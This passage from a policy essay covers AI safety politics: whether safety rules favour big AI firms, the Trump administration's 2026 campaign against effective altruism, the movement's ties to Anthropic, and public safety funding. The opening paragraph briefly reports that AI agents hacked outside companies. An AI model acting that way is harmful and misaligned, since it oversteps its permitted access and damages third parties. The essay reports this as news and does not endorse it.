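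The line between present and future harm is also less clear than it was in 2023. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that several heads of AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, after AI agents hacked outside companies. People worried about losing control of AI and people worried about data security now have reason to ask for some of the same protections.

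### Whether safety talk helps the largest companies

On the second day at Bletchley, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, told ministers and executives that they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors" (Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*). Companies with the most data, computing and money had already gained a great deal of power, and governments were now asking them how to manage the result.

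Safety rules could help large AI companies in two ways. First, they could raise costs for everyone. If a licence required £10 million of testing, Google could easily afford it, but a start-up might have to give up. Second, they could draw attention away from other harms. Müller and Spielkamp pointed out that the risk of superintelligence costs companies nothing in the near term. The companies' profits are safe if people keep control of AI and no longer matter if people lose it. A company can therefore fund research on extinction and look responsible while it resists rules on manipulation or energy use.

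Britain ended up with voluntary testing and no law on frontier AI, which fits this account fairly well. However, longtermist groups such as CLTR had wanted regulation, so the lack of a law was a defeat for them. The testing rules they proposed would have applied only to the most capable models, which start-ups could rarely afford to build. That answers the worry about costs for small developers, though a badly chosen threshold might still make the rules apply to them.

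Some of the AI industry evidently sees talk of catastrophe as a threat. According to Curi and Caputo, the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft have been trying to promote a more positive message about AI. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identifies more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to share articles. The articles mostly favoured the industry, and some attacked "AI doomers". One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Most of the payments are inferred, and Model Republic is run by the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies. Still, the industry's supporters would have little reason to pay for attacks on "doomers" if fear of AI reliably helped the industry.

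The companies' interests differ, and even a single company may welcome a voluntary test that makes it look trustworthy and later oppose a law that could delay its next model. The charge of self-interest is therefore much stronger against voluntary schemes than against proposals that would let a government stop a release.

### The campaign of September 2026

David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, had been making a different accusation for almost a year. In November 2025 he claimed that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy had turned Americans against AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. He cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and benefits.

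The poll does not support Sacks's explanation. In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out, Ipsos had published similar figures of 78 per cent in China and 35 per cent in the United States. American opinion had therefore become slightly more favourable in the years when the foundation increased its AI safety spending the most.

Sacks's view became the administration's message in September 2026, after the company heads called for a slower pace. On 14 September, Trump called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and put them on his list of hoaxes, alongside climate change and his impeachments (Basu 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during a live interview at a technology conference and told the audience that "the robots will not be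 taking over".

The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the effective altruism movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric". By 17 September, Semafor was describing a campaign of pro-AI memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy (Gold 2026, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*).

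A memo by an outside political adviser to Trump then circulated in the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruists had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and preferred "future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser also placed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the foundation of the movement, according to Curi and Caputo, who obtained the memo. In fact Ord and another Oxford philosopher, William MacAskill, had started Giving What We Can in 2009. Amodei has said he is not a member of the movement, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has said she doesn't "identify with that terminology".

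The remark about hypothetical people is a fair criticism of some longtermist philosophy, but the company heads were warning about systems they expected to build soon.

In October the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated AI slowdown (Wang 2026, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*). Advocacy groups routinely plan campaigns, and the administration also planned its meme campaign. It would be more serious if the groups had hidden their funders or knowingly made false claims.

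### How far the worry extends beyond the movement

The main reply to the campaign is that far more people worry about AI than belong to the movement. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its attacks, and concern about AI safety had become bipartisan in Congress.

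A poll like this shows how common the worry is but not where it came from. Effective altruists could have helped to spread it through the people and institutes they funded, but OpenAI's release of ChatGPT could have spread it too. Many Americans also have more immediate reasons to dislike AI, such as its effects on their jobs and electricity bills. The administration would have to persuade these people too, and attacking a philosophy most of them have never studied seems unlikely to do that.

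The movement is also less united than its opponents suggest. Abi Olvera, a former diplomat involved in it since 2017, wrote in October that many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not expect AI to kill everyone (Olvera 2026, *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*). She credits the movement's work on malaria and childhood vaccination with saving about 340,000 lives. Some Democrats also criticise the movement. One donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that its members' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

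### Too close to the companies

Other critics think effective altruists are too friendly to the AI industry. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, AI Frontiers published Connor Williams's essay *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026). Williams thinks the movement has also become too open to handing the future to AI, and wants "humanists" to take the lead.

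There is plenty of evidence that effective altruism and Anthropic are close. Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when it funded OpenAI, is married to Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic co-founder. Many of Anthropic's first employees came from the movement. Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate of the risk from AI was in the same range as Ord's, left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Anthropic's flotation has made some effective altruists very rich, as Shultz (2026) complains in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*.

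Some safety researchers have broken with Anthropic. On the day the company floated, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. One protester, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it wanted to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer could succeed commercially.

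The White House and Williams accuse the movement of opposite faults, but both cite many of the same ties as evidence. Those ties could give effective altruists a voice inside a company but make them reluctant to oppose its most valuable plans. People studying how a model works may need to be inside the company, but the decision whether to build it is better made by people who own no shares in the company. That is a good argument for public funding, as long as officials disclose their own ties.

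### Effects on public funding

The campaign has had no visible effect on public budgets for AI safety so far. Congress set the American centre's 2026 funding months before the attacks and had not settled its 2027 funding by early December. Trump announced a voluntary safety pact with the companies two weeks after calling fears of AI a hoax.

The Defense Department has denounced effective altruism, but it still wants some of the research the movement supports. The AI Forge programme at DARPA, the department's research agency, covers interpretability and control, which effective altruist donors have funded for years. DARPA had not awarded any of the programme's grants by the summer, so it could still change or cancel them.

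Funding rose in Britain, where the government announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute in October, more than a month after the American campaign began.

The damage to partnerships between governments and donors may be greater. An American official would now take a political risk by accepting a grant like the one Open Philanthropy recommended for the National Science Foundation's safety programme, or even by hiring someone whose earlier work the foundation had funded. Open Philanthropy is the field's largest donor, so avoiding everyone it has funded would rule out many of the most experienced researchers.
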